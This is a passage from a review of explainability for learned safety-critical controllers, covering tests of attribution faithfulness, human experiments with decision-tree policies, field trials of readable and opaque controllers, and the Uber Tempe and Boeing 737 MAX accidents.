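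Researchers now often run simpler tests. According to *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), they usually remove the inputs or states that an explanation marks as critical and measure how far performance falls. Removing those it marks as unimportant should have little effect. *DeepFaith* (2025) notes that several measures of this type compare the total importance an explanation assigns to a group of inputs with the effect of altering that group. It then trains a network to produce explanations that score well on such measures, so how much a high score means depends on how good the measures are.

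Both tests can remove an input only by replacing it with another value, which is a problem for controllers. A grey patch may be neutral in a photograph, but to a braking controller a gap of 0 metres means a crash. Even in images, as Atrey and colleagues note, the altered picture may be one that the game could never produce, and then the network's reaction means little. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) addresses this concern in its definition of a faithful explanation. The importance scores must predict, within a stated tolerance, the effects of changes, and those changes must be of a kind that appeared in the model's training.

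The braking monitor shows how an exact attribution can fail such a test. When the gap is short and the front car is braking, each input has a Shapley value of 0.36. If the front car had not been braking, the monitor would still have braked because of the short gap, so the actual effect of that change is 0. An investigator relying on the Shapley value might instead expect the monitor to have been less likely to brake. The values are calculated correctly, but they divide credit fairly between two sufficient causes and don't predict what changing one of them would do.

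In practice, the agreement can be weak even without such a construction. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) tested SHAP, a widely used way of estimating Shapley values, on 116 internal features of a language model. The study altered each feature and compared the effect with the feature's SHAP score. The scores' correlation with the size of the effect was 0.26 for a linear model and 0.28 for a small neural network, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. The scores did not significantly predict whether the effect would be positive or negative. The linear model's own weights predicted the direction better, with a correlation of 0.41.

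Agreement also depended on where the experimenters altered the feature, and was higher when they altered it only at the last word fragment of the text than when they altered it throughout. None of this establishes how well SHAP describes a braking policy. To test that, engineers would have to change one measurement at a time to values a car could really meet, then run the simulation for several seconds, because each command affects later measurements.

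### Which method suits whom

The table compares the methods for a typical safety-critical controller. "Exact" means that the explanation agrees with whatever is running the machine.

| Method | Global or local | Exact or approximate | Usable for proof | Suitable inputs | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directly trained tree | Global | Exact | Yes | A few meaningful measurements | Training settles on a poor policy |
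| Tree with formulas in the leaves | Global | Exact | Yes | A few meaningful measurements | Long formulas are hard to follow |
| Short program or single formula | Global | Exact if deployed | Often, depending on the operations | Measurements or object positions | Little evidence from difficult tasks |
| Distilled replacement tree | Global | Exact, though it only approximates its teacher | Yes, for the tree | A few meaningful measurements | Copying adds faults, or the teacher is poor |
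| Distilled surrogate tree | Global, with local paths | Approximate | Only with a useful bound on disagreements | A few meaningful measurements | It is wrong in rare states |
| Saliency map | Local | Approximate | No | Mostly images | People infer a strategy from one picture |
| Shapley values | Local | Usually approximate | No | Measurements, at a cost that doubles with each one | They don't predict the effect of a single change |
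| Counterfactual | Local | Exact if checked on the controller | Only if the search is complete | Measurements | It may describe an impossible state |
| Language-model text based on a tree | Local | Approximate | No | Measurements or object positions | It contains plausible inventions |

Distillation is most useful to the design engineer. It works with any controller the engineer can run in a simulator, and it gives an overview that no collection of local explanations provides. If a branch of the tree looks wrong, the engineer can test the network in the states that lead there. An engineer who wants to deploy a tree of limited size should also train one directly and compare the two on safety violations as well as reward, since neither approach consistently produces the better tree.

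A certifying authority can verify a deployed tree in the same way whether it was distilled or trained directly, so it has no reason to prefer one over the other. If a network remains the controller, a proof about the network or a verified monitor is more useful to the authority than a surrogate tree.

Distillation could help train pilots if it produces a decision tree small enough to remember, but pilots must then also learn where the tree differs from the real controller. Free-text explanations from a language model are a poor choice for training as long as readers fail to notice what the model made up.

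A surrogate is a poor choice for accident investigators. They can instead change one recorded measurement at a time, rerun the original controller and report what it would have done. The injured person can use the same result. If investigators find that the car would have braked had the person been two metres closer, an independent expert can check the finding, and a court can ask why the limit was where it was.

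## Experiments on whether people understand tree policies

Most technical papers on tree policies count nodes and call the smaller tree more explainable. Topin and colleagues, for example, state that people can contemplate a small enough tree as a whole, but they cite other literature for this claim and do not test it on people. *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020) criticizes an earlier tree method for lacking human experiments, without which nobody knows how far its claim of interpretability is true.

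Siu, Leahy and Mann (*STL*, 2023) checked how common this gap is for robot rules written in temporal logic, a formal language for stating what must happen always, eventually or within a set time. They found 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that claimed people could interpret such rules, but none had tested the claim on anyone except its own authors.

Asking people for their opinions is only a small improvement. Kohler and colleagues approached AI experts and got answers from 19 people, who looked at four types of policy for the game Pong and chose the one they considered most interpretable. The researchers told them in the instructions that they did "not have to carefully read" the policies. Such a vote shows which policy looks readable, but testing whether people understand a policy requires a task with right and wrong answers.

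### Calculating the output by hand

Paleja and colleagues tested how well people understood their driving trees, which have formulas in the leaves. They gave 34 people, with an average age of 25, a policy and a list of measurements, and asked them to work out the acceleration and lane change the policy would command. Each person did this three times with a tree, three times with a tree's rules written as a paragraph, and three times with a neural network.

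People were significantly more accurate with the tree than with the network, and significantly and much faster. The paragraph did about as well as the tree in accuracy, speed and ratings, so the advantage may come from short, explicit rules rather than from the diagram. Practice didn't help. People did best on the first of their three questions, perhaps because they got tired or because the first question involved fewer cars. A picture of the traffic didn't help either.

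The network is a weak baseline in this test, because an engineer would run it on a computer instead of multiplying its weights by hand. *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes a smaller test with 15 people and pole-balancing policies, in which the researchers even simplified the network's weights to make the calculation less frustrating. People can also work through a policy without understanding it. Someone can correctly apply a rule that says to change lanes above a certain speed and never notice that it steers the car into a lorry. The experiment therefore supports the claim that small trees are simulatable, but not the claim that readers will find their faults.

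### Predicting the next move

*Natural Language Specification of Reinforcement Learning Policies through Differentiable Decision Trees* (2021) describes a larger experiment with 231 people from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Participants watched a one-minute video of a simulated car on a highway, then saw four eight-second clips and chose from five options what the car would do next. They then repeated the task with an explanation of the car's policy, which was a decision tree, a text, a simplified and indented version of the text, or a short program.

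People got an estimated 1.3 more of the four predictions right with the tree than with the simplified text, and 1.1 more than with the ordinary text. People with little computing experience, however, predicted better with the simplified text than with the tree or the program. One participant called the program "functionally useless" for the task. *Towards Reconciling Usability and Usefulness of Explainable AI Methodologies* (Tambwekar, 2023) also reports that people understood a self-driving car better from a tree, but this appears to be the same experiment, so it adds no independent support.

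In Zhang and colleagues' study of simulated rescue robots, 29 university students predicted a robot's next move, first without an explanation and then with one. There were four kinds of explanation: text a language model wrote from the path through a surrogate tree, text a language model wrote from examples of the robot's behaviour, the path itself in template sentences, and text by a human expert.

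The researchers compared the odds of a correct prediction, which are the number of right answers divided by the number of wrong ones. The odds were four times as high with the language model's path-based text as with no explanation, which would take someone who is right half the time unaided to 80%. The expert's text did not lead to significantly different accuracy. The odds with the language model's path-based text were also 18 times as high as with the path in template sentences. Together, the two ratios suggest that students predicted less accurately with the template sentences than with no explanation, although the researchers did not test that comparison.

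One possible reason is that a path lists the conditions for the current action, while the students had to predict the next one. To do that, they needed to know the robot's strategy, such as searching every room before clearing any rubble, which the language model could infer from the path. This weakens the common assumption that a path through a tree is by itself a usable explanation of a single decision.

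### Working alongside the machine

An operator has to act as well as predict. *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming* (Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues, 2022) tested both abilities in Minecraft, a game about collecting materials and building things. Each player had a robot partner controlled by two hand-designed trees with four leaves each. One tree inferred what the human was doing, and the other used that inference to choose the robot's action.

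In the prediction experiment, 48 people watched three games of about ten minutes each. Every two minutes, the researchers blanked the screen and asked questions. One game came with no explanation, one with a short phrase giving the trees' current outputs, and one with the full trees and the active path highlighted. Compared with no explanation, both kinds of explanation improved viewers' answers about how the robot made decisions, and the full trees also helped them predict its behaviour.

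These viewers had no other task, like the participants in an earlier study by Anderson and colleagues, who only watched an agent play a strategy game. The researchers then had 30 other people work with the robot to build a house of 89 blocks and fittings as quickly as possible. They classed 17 of them as experts and 13 as novices, based on how fast each had built the house alone.

The novices finished sooner with the short phrase than without an explanation, but the trees did not speed them up. The experts took longer with explanations than without, and longer when the display showed both trees than when it showed only the one that chose the robot's actions. The researchers suggest that the experts already had a good idea of what a cooperative robot would do, so reading about it took more time than it saved. The groups were small, and the researchers set the cutoff between experts and novices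 only after seeing the building times, so the difference between the groups needs confirmation.

In *Designs for Enabling Collaboration in Human-Machine Teaming via Interactive and Explainable Systems* (2024), Paleja, Chang and colleagues had 50 people play Overcooked with an AI partner. In this game, two cooks make and serve soup. Each person played four rounds in each of two kitchens and could study any explanation between rounds, so they did not have to read it while playing. Two groups of ten had the same partner, controlled by a fixed tree, but only one group saw the tree.

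Showing people the tree did not measurably improve the team's score, even though the tree had only two leaves in one kitchen and three in the other. This is weak evidence that trees are useless, because comparing two groups of ten people can reliably detect only a very large difference, roughly 1.3 standard deviations. The leaves also gave probabilities for several actions instead of one fixed action, so even a careful reader could not be sure what the partner would do.

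Another group could edit the tree between rounds. In the kitchen where cooperation was optional, this group scored higher than both groups with the fixed tree and improved from round to round. In the other kitchen, where a barrier forced the cooks to pass items to each other, editing brought no significant gain. Across the groups, people familiar with decision trees improved more in the kitchen with optional cooperation. Reading the tree therefore seems to have helped mainly when people could also edit it, which supports the argument about maintenance better than the one about operators.

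The best partner was a neural network that nobody could inspect. It beat every version of the tree in the kitchen with the barrier. In the other kitchen, it beat the fixed trees but did not significantly outperform the editable one. The network was already the stronger player in simulations without people, with average scores of 403 against 315 in one kitchen and 295 against 171 in the other, so these results don't show that opacity helps. A readable controller has to make up for any such performance gap before its readability benefits the team.

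Neither game required players to respond within seconds. Building a house takes minutes, and a wrong guess about the partner wastes only a little time. If two four-leaf trees were a distraction in Minecraft, a tree on a cockpit display is unlikely to help a pilot who must react to an advisory within five seconds. A short status phrase is more promising, but it helped only novices, so it may not help trained pilots.

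### Approving or rejecting a rule

The experiment by Siu and colleagues comes closest to a certifier's work, because people had to decide whether a rule was good enough. The rules were for a game of capture the flag on a grid, in which a blue team has to fetch a flag and bring it home while avoiding red opponents, who never move. Each of the 62 participants judged 30 rules for the blue team. A rule was valid only if every plan that obeyed it would win. If a rule was invalid, participants had to say whether some plans could obey it and still lose, or whether no plan could obey it at all. The researchers presented each rule as a formula, an indented English text or a decision tree, and paid a bonus for every correct answer.

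On average, people judged 45% of the rules correctly. Half of the rules were valid, so answering "valid" every time would have scored about 50%. Participants leaned towards approval. They accepted valid rules more often than they rejected them, but they did the same with rules that allowed the blue team to lose, which is the dangerous kind of error for a certifying authority.

The tree format did not significantly improve accuracy over the formula or the text. People were almost as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. Familiarity with formal methods correlated weakly with higher scores (0.28), but the 13 participants who had it tended to be overconfident.

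This task was harder than reading an ordinary policy. An ordinary policy gives one action for each state, whereas these rules allowed many plans, and the reader had to imagine the ones that might fail. Still, a safety reviewer faces a similar problem, because a policy can look sensible in each state and lead to a crash several steps later. Verification programs are designed to find such failures, so these results are evidence against relying on a human reader to find them.

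### Size and the complexity of the tests

The experiments provide little support for using node counts to measure comprehension. The rules that Siu and colleagues used had between 17 and 49 symbols and two to four levels of nesting, and neither length nor nesting significantly affected accuracy. Size may still matter, because even the longest rule was short compared with a real controller, and scores were so low overall that they had little room to fall.

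In the Minecraft experiment, experts were slower with two trees than with one, but the second tree also contained a different kind of information, so size may not have been the cause. The researchers did not vary the trees' depth. After their experiment with driving trees, Paleja and colleagues conceded that the relationship between a tree's depth, the number of variables in its formulas and its interpretability "is not clear". These studies don't establish that readers understand a tree with 11 nodes better than one with 31, although a tree with 100,000 nodes is clearly too large for people to take in.

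None of these experiments varied the complexity of the predicates while keeping the size of the tree constant. A study by Bollin and colleagues, summarised by Siu and colleagues, suggests what might happen. Students on a course about formal specifications interpreted 89% of individual symbols correctly, but only 79% of logical implications and 63% of incomplete operations. They found it easier to read a condition than to work out what follows from it. A tree with a few long formulas leaves the reader less to look through but requires more reasoning.

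Researchers could use the two cruise-control trees of Ashok and colleagues to test whether a tree with fewer nodes is easier to understand. One has 987 nodes with simple comparisons and the other has 11 nodes with long formulas, but both permit exactly the same actions. Researchers could ask engineers the same questions about each tree, such as whether the car may accelerate in a given state and which change in the traffic would forbid it. If engineers did no better with the small tree, its node count would have been a poor guide to how easy it is to understand.

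### Liking an explanation and understanding it

Several of these experiments also asked people what they thought of the explanations. Their ratings often failed to match the help they got.

| Comparison | Effect on the task | What people preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Highway car: tree or simplified text | More correct predictions with the tree | Rated the simplified text more useful |
| Rescue robot: language-model text based on the tree path or on examples | Far more accurate predictions with the path | No significant preference |
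| Rescue robot: language-model text based on the path or an expert's text | No significant difference in accuracy | Preferred the expert's text |
| Minecraft robot: trees or no explanation | Neither novices nor experts built faster with the trees | Rated the robot with trees as more intelligent and a better teammate |

The Minecraft result is the clearest sign that explanations alone can raise trust. Paleja and colleagues told players that they would work with three different robots, but all three ran the same program. Players reported more trust in the robot when they saw only the action tree than when they had no explanation, even though the robot was no more reliable and they benefited no more from working with it.

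Impressions of performance can also mislead people. In the highway experiment, some participants watched a video of the car reaching the finish, and others watched one of it crashing. The same policy drove the car in both videos, but those who saw it succeed viewed the explanations more favourably. One good demonstration might similarly lead a customer or an official to judge a controller's documentation too generously.

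In interviews after the rescue-robot experiment, some students acknowledged that an explanation did not fit the robot's strategy, yet they liked it at least as much as the accurate one. They reasoned that it could have been true of a different robot.

In the cooking game, people generally did give better ratings to partners that helped them score more. But a questionnaire on trust can't replace a test of understanding, and EASA is right not to use trust as its measure of a good explanation. The most serious form of over-trust would be an operator letting a faulty controller continue because its explanation sounds convincing. None of these experiments measured that, since none gave people a controller that started to fail and recorded how long they took to step in.

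### What the results say about trained professionals

The participants were mostly students, online workers and young adults who play games. None of the experiments described here tested certifying officials, airline pilots, plant operators or accident investigators. The evidence also comes from a small group of researchers, and Matthew Gombolay of Georgia Tech co-authored six of the papers.

Training could make trees more useful. Computing experience helped people read the highway trees, and familiarity with trees was associated with faster improvement in the cooking game. The cooking experiment lasted about 70 minutes, including the questionnaires, while a professional might study one controller for months.

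Experience could also make a tree unnecessary, as it may have done for the Minecraft experts. Technical training does not eliminate reasoning errors, however. Siu and colleagues cite experiments by Vinter and others in which computer scientists trained in Z, a formal specification language, sometimes relied on everyday rules of thumb, especially when a specification mentioned familiar objects. Short courses helped people read the notation but not interpret it correctly, and years of experience predicted accuracy best.

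The test conditions also differ from professional work in ways that may matter more than the participants' age. Half of the rules in capture the flag were faulty, and participants knew that their job was to judge them. An authority usually receives designs that the manufacturer has already tested, so faults are rarer and reviewers, who have more reason to expect a good design, could have a stronger tendency to approve it. On the other hand, reviewers work in teams, use analysis tools and can ask the manufacturer questions, while the participants could do none of these things. An experiment with planted faults would therefore be more convincing if working reviewers examined a controller of realistic size with their normal tools.

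## What engineering practice and accidents show

Few readable policies of the kinds described so far have controlled a real machine, and most of those that did ran for days or weeks. Opaque learned controllers have longer operating records, but most of the accounts come from the organisations that built the controllers, and independent investigations are routine only after serious accidents.

### A warehouse robot with a readable policy

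In 2021, Ashok and colleagues wrote that someone in manufacturing had used dtControl to gain insight into a controller and check that it was correct. Their only source is a private communication from Jonis Kiesbye of the Technical University of Munich, and dtControl's website lists no industrial users. The claim probably refers to a robot arm that Kiesbye and others described in a 2022 paper, which Grover (2024) reprints in his thesis, *Efficient Control via Reachability Synthesis for Cyber-Physical Systems*. The arm picked clothes from boxes in a warehouse and put them on a sorter.

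The engineers described the robot's situation with 14 variables, such as whether the gripper was free, and these variables gave about 1.36 million reachable states. A model checker computed the best action for each state, and dtControl turned the resulting table into a decision tree with 213 tests.

During design, a different tree showed them the probability of finishing the job from each state, so a branch with probability 0 revealed a situation the robot could not get out of. In one such branch, the camera had found the item but the robot had no feasible way to grasp it. An engineer could then add a recovery action, such as asking a person to mark a grasp point, and repeat the analysis. At first, the robot could reach the goal from only 7.4% of the physically possible states. Six automatic recovery actions raised this to 40.8%, and four more that ask a person for help raised it to 100%.

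In a two-day trial, the robot handled 134 items and had 58 faults, such as picking up two garments at once. It resolved almost all of them by itself, and after five failures on the same item it called a human operator. Every item reached the sorter. That is encouraging, but a robot that permanently failed on one item in fifty would still have a 7% chance of handling 134 items without such a failure.

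The case best supports using trees to find gaps in a design. Even there, Grover writes that explainability made recovery actions easy to find but concedes that the experimental results do not show this. There was no comparison group of engineers working from a plain list of the failing states. There is better evidence that the tree is faster. It chose an action in about 11 microseconds, while a conventional planner working from the same model took 0.094 seconds. A mistake in this job usually meant a dropped garment, so the trial provides little evidence about safety-critical use.

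### Heating, cooling and home batteries

An, Ding and Du (2024), in *Go Beyond Black-box Policies*, distilled decision trees from a learned controller for heating and cooling. The controller searched randomly among possible plans, so under the same weather it might choose a heating target of 15 degrees in one run and 22 in the next. They recorded its most frequent choice for each situation and trained a tree on those choices. They tested one tree for each of two American cities, in a simulated five-zone building in January.

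| Result | Pittsburgh | Tucson |
|---|---|---|
| Nodes in the tree | 1,199 | 3,291 |
| Energy the tree saved in a month, compared with the default rules | 149.6 kWh | 71.8 kWh |
| Energy a rival learned controller saved | 129.6 kWh | 32.5 kWh |
| Leaves corrected after the formal check | 0 | 88 |
| Estimated probability of staying comfortable | 94.6% | 95.1% |

An and colleagues report that their trees saved 68.4% more energy than the rival and improved comfort by 14.8%. The energy figure averages the gains in the two cities, about 15% and 121%. If we add up the kilowatt-hours instead, the trees saved 37% more.

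The formal check covers every possible input. For each leaf, a program collects the tests on the path from the root and works out which room temperatures can lead there. If the room is too cold, the leaf must set a target above the current temperature, and if it is too warm, a target below. In the Tucson tree, 88 leaves broke the rule for cold rooms, and the program replaced their targets with the middle of the comfort range. After this repair, the controller always sets its target in the right direction, but the check doesn't guarantee that the room gets warm enough or that its temperature won't overshoot.

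The probability of staying comfortable is a weaker result because it comes from random samples and a learned model of the building. It also covers only one 15-minute step. A small risk at each step adds up, although An and colleagues argue that checking one step is equivalent to checking any number of them. If each step independently had a 5% chance of leaving the comfort range, the chance of leaving it within an hour would be about 19%.

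A decision tree with 3,291 nodes is too large for anyone to understand, and controlling the building apparently did not require one that large. As An and colleagues trained trees on more recorded decisions, the trees kept growing, but the quality of control stopped improving after about 100 decisions, which produce a tree with at most 100 leaves.

Much smaller trees have run on real equipment. A method called TreeC simulates many candidate trees, keeps the one with the lowest cost and then prunes it. The example trees in *How to Effectively Manage the Energy in Residential Systems* (2026), a thesis on the method, have zero to four tests. *TreeC* (2023) reports that in a simulated home with a heat pump, electricity cost €0.033 per square metre with the tree and €0.208 with simple hand-written rules, and that the tree also caused less discomfort.

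That advantage did not appear in a later hardware trial on a different task. *Real-world validation of safe reinforcement learning, model predictive control* (Ruddick, Ceusters and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial on four copies of a house's electrical system, built with real batteries, solar panels, and heaters that imitated household appliances and a charging car. Over 48 days, the trees, simple rules and a controller that planned ahead with forecasts had costs within 0.6% of each other. A reinforcement learning controller had costs 25.5% higher, but it was still learning during the trial.

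Under the decision tree for the first house, the battery charges when electricity is near its lowest price of the day, and otherwise stores spare solar power and supplies the house. The car charges fast when the battery is almost full. Otherwise, it charges at a medium rate before 15:30 and slowly afterwards.

The third house had a bad rule that charged its battery from midnight until 15:00. This may have made sense in the training months of January to March, when there was little sun, but from April to June it meant buying electricity that the solar panels could have supplied. Ruddick and colleagues found the cause by comparing the four houses' trees, and a simulation showed that replacing the rule would have saved €10.50, enough to make the trees cheaper than the simple rules overall. The readable form made the diagnosis easy, but it did not prevent the mistake, because the rule went into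 operation even though it was short enough for anyone to read before the trial began.

The forecasting controller had faults that were harder to spot. After a meter failure, its program received the previous day's data in the wrong order, predicted solar power in the middle of the night and charged the car too fast. Ruddick and colleagues say they would have struggled to notice such errors without a simulation to compare with the real system. The trees used fewer inputs and avoided this kind of error, but they had a smaller one. Their car-battery reading was 100 times too low for the first few days.

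A safety layer also checked every controller's commands and corrected those that would overload the grid connection. Its formula assumed that the equipment drew no reactive power, which loads a cable without doing useful work. The real equipment drew a lot of it, and one house's main circuit breaker blew. The researchers corrected the formula halfway through. Like the monitor designed for dry roads, the rule was simple and explicit but rested on a false assumption.

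### What made operators accept opaque controllers

The best-known example comes from Google, which is also the source of this account. At first, neural networks recommended cooling settings for its data centres, and staff checked and applied them by hand. In 2018, Google announced that the system now applied the settings itself. Every five minutes, it predicts how possible settings would affect energy use and picks the most efficient one that meets its safety constraints. It discards options whose effects it cannot predict with enough confidence, and the local control system checks each command again. Staff can switch to rule-based control at any time.

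Google reported average savings of about 30%. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo et al., 2022), by a team that included DeepMind and Google researchers, reported savings of about 9% and 13% in live trials at two commercial sites, so the 30% figure may not be typical.

In early 2022, the automation company Yokogawa and the chemical company JSR let a reinforcement learning controller run a distillation column for 35 days. Operators had previously adjusted its valves by hand. The companies say they tested the policy on a plant simulator before connecting it to the existing control system. The plant, now part of ENEOS Materials, adopted the controller permanently in 2023, and Yokogawa says the controller uses 40% less steam than manual control.

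The X-62A, a modified F-16 fighter, is the most dangerous of these cases. Learned controllers first flew it in December 2022, and in September 2023 one flew mock combat against a human-piloted F-16. Safety pilots aboard the X-62A could take over, but DARPA, the US defence research agency that ran the programme, says they did not have to during the mock fights. It also reports that the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 flights. At that pace, a certifier who relied on reading the policy would have had to reread it for almost every flight.

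Learned controllers have also run ordinary buildings. Ruddick and colleagues describe one that reduced an office's heating demand by 16.6% to 18.2% over three months and another that ran air handling in a university building for a year. Researchers in such trials almost always train the controller offline in a simulator, so that trial and error during training doesn't affect the occupants.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Heat Pump and Underfloor Heating Control* (2026) describes a recent example in an occupied home. The researchers trained several controllers on a detailed computer model of the house and installed the best one without further adjustment. They also tested how well the controllers worked after the building's insulation had worsened, and analysed which variables influenced the controllers' decisions. Explanation was at least part of the evaluation, though nothing suggests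 that the residents required it.

Acceptance did not depend on a human-readable policy in any of these published accounts. Operators relied on simulation, command limits, and a fallback system or person. This doesn't show that explanations are unnecessary in more dangerous settings. If a data centre's cooling controller behaves oddly, staff can usually return to the old rules before anything breaks. Only the X-62A could have killed someone within seconds, and it had trained pilots whose main task was to watch it.

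### The cases nobody publishes

Companies and researchers are more likely to publish a success than a failure, so published cases make any kind of controller look better than it is. Suppose 40 companies try a new controller and it works for 10 of them. If 9 of those 10 publish their results but only 1 of the other 30 does, 90% of the published cases are successes, although the controller worked for only 25% of the companies that tried it.

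The same filter affects details within a case. A company can choose a favourable comparison period or leave out the weeks when staff switched the controller off. Ruddick and colleagues were unusually open about excluding 19 of the trial's 67 days, and gave reasons ranging from unresponsive batteries to tripped circuit breakers. Most company announcements contain nothing comparable, so a reader can't tell how often the fallback took over.

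We therefore can't compare the success rates of readable and opaque controllers. Opaque controllers have more published successes, but large companies have also built more of them and have more reason to advertise them. Accident reports have the opposite bias, because investigators mostly study failures. The advantage of these reports is that the investigators did not build the machine and can demand its records.

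### The Tempe crash

On 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) used the car's logs to reconstruct the last seconds before the crash.

| Time before impact | What the system did |
|---|---|
| 5.6 seconds | It detected her and classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.7 seconds | It switched between "vehicle" and "other" |
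| 2.6 seconds | It classified her as a bicycle |
| 1.5 seconds | It classified her as "other" again and planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 seconds | It recognised that a collision was imminent and began a one-second wait |
| 0.2 seconds | It began to slow down and sounded an alert |

Besides inputs and outputs, the logs contained intermediate results, such as the object's classification and predicted path, which helped the investigators separate faults in perception from faults in the braking rules.

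Much of the trouble was in perception and prediction. Whenever the classification changed, the system stopped using the object's earlier positions to predict its path, so it repeatedly discarded the evidence that Herzberg was moving across the road. Its design also did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. A decision tree that controlled only the brakes would have received the same wrong predictions, and an inspector might have found all its rules sensible.

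But people had deliberately designed some of the decisive rules. Uber's engineers had added the one-second wait to prevent unnecessary emergency braking after false alarms. If the car had slowed at 7 m/s² from the start of the wait, it would have hit Herzberg at roughly 15 miles per hour instead of 39, by a simple calculation that ignores brake delay. A reviewer with a list of such rules could have asked what happens when the alarm is real. The reviewer would have needed clear documentation of the whole system, including how it discarded old positions, and not just a readable driving policy.

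Uber relied on a human supervisor as its fallback, but she was looking at her phone until about a second before the impact. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and poor supervision of its operators among the contributing factors. Uber also disabled Volvo's built-in emergency braking when its own system was driving. When Volvo simulated 20 variations of the crash, the braking system avoided the collision in 17. An independent braking system would therefore probably have done more to protect Herzberg than an explanation of the controller.

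### The Boeing 737 MAX

MCAS, a function in the Boeing 737 MAX's flight control software, contained no machine learning, and its makers could read every rule in it. It was meant to push the nose down if the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, called the angle of attack, became too high. In simplified form, the original version fits into a tree with three tests:

1. If the flaps are extended, do nothing.
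2. If they are retracted but the autopilot is on, do nothing.
3. If the autopilot is off and the measured angle of attack is above a threshold, turn the horizontal stabiliser on the tail by up to 2.5 degrees to push the nose down.

MCAS, an automatic flight-control function on the Boeing 737 MAX, measured the angle of attack using a single sensor. On Lion Air Flight 610 in October 2018, that sensor's reading was about 21 degrees too high. The pilots raised the nose more than 20 times, and MCAS kept pushing it down again until the aircraft crashed into the sea. In March 2019, a false reading set off MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, which also crashed. The two accidents killed 346 people.

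The rule did what its designers had specified, so a proof that the software met its specification would not have prevented the accidents either. The designers' assumptions about the rest of the aircraft were wrong. Indonesia's accident investigators criticised the reliance on a single sensor and the assumptions about how pilots would react. The NTSB found that Boeing had used a simulator to test how pilots handle an unintended MCAS command, but without the other warnings that a faulty sensor sets off at the same time. The crews on the accident flights had to deal with several alarms at once.

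Boeing had left MCAS out of the Lion Air pilots' manuals, so they could not have read the rule it followed. Their case supports the argument that operators need to know what an automatic system can do. However, the crew of the aircraft's previous flight did not know about MCAS either, and they landed safely after switching off the electric motor that moves the stabiliser. By the time of the Ethiopian crash, Boeing had told airlines about MCAS. That crew also switched off the motor, but knowing the cause did not enable them to recover, because at high speed they could not move the stabiliser enough by hand.

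Before the aircraft returned to service, the US Federal Aviation Administration required design changes, new training and new manuals. The software now compares readings from two sensors and disables MCAS if they differ too much. MCAS can act only once each time the angle of attack becomes too high, and pilots can always overpower it by pulling back on the control column. Operators demanded the same kinds of protection for opaque controllers.

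### What engineers and assessors say they want

For *The Contribution of XAI for the Safe Development and Certification of AI* (2024), Fresz, Göbels and colleagues interviewed 15 experts from Germany, Austria and Switzerland who knew both explanation methods and certification. The interviews took place between January and March 2024, and two researchers coded the transcripts. The participants came from the interviewers' own networks and already worked on these topics, so they probably think more about explainability than the average safety engineer.

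They mostly valued explanations as a tool for developers. Several had used explanations to find errors in a model, check whether its behaviour was plausible or understand the data better. Many chose SHAP because it is free and easy to use, even though they doubted its reliability. Projects failed when the intended readers could not understand the explanations or had no time for them, or when nobody knew enough to judge whether a correlation was real.

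The experts disagreed about the role of explanations in certification. Some expected it to be minor, because performance thresholds already exist and explanation methods for complex systems are not robust enough. Others argued that anything that helps find faults belongs in certification, as minor evidence alongside testing and formal verification. Almost all thought explainability either cannot really be measured or can be measured only by testing it with users. Participants also recommended simple, interpretable models wherever possible, which is closer to Rudin's position than to a demand for better explanations of black boxes.

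*The Thousand Faces of Explainable AI Along the Machine Learning Life Cycle* (2023) concludes from industry interviews that explanation methods can help identify errors and support safety audits, but cannot establish a safety claim alone. It also reports that safety engineers generally do not know these methods, so explanations included in a safety case would be judged by people with little experience of them.

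Other surveys have even less to do with controllers. *Explainability as a Compliance Requirement* (2025) reports interviews with ten requirements engineers from regulated industries, recruited through LinkedIn, about AI tools that help write design documents. Each interview lasted 90 to 120 minutes.

Two experts whom Fresz and colleagues interviewed raised a problem specific to certification. Assessors normally assume that a manufacturer's evidence is correct and check whether it meets the standard. A post hoc explanation can be wrong even when nobody has cheated, so either the manufacturer must guarantee its correctness or the assessor must learn enough about the method to check it.
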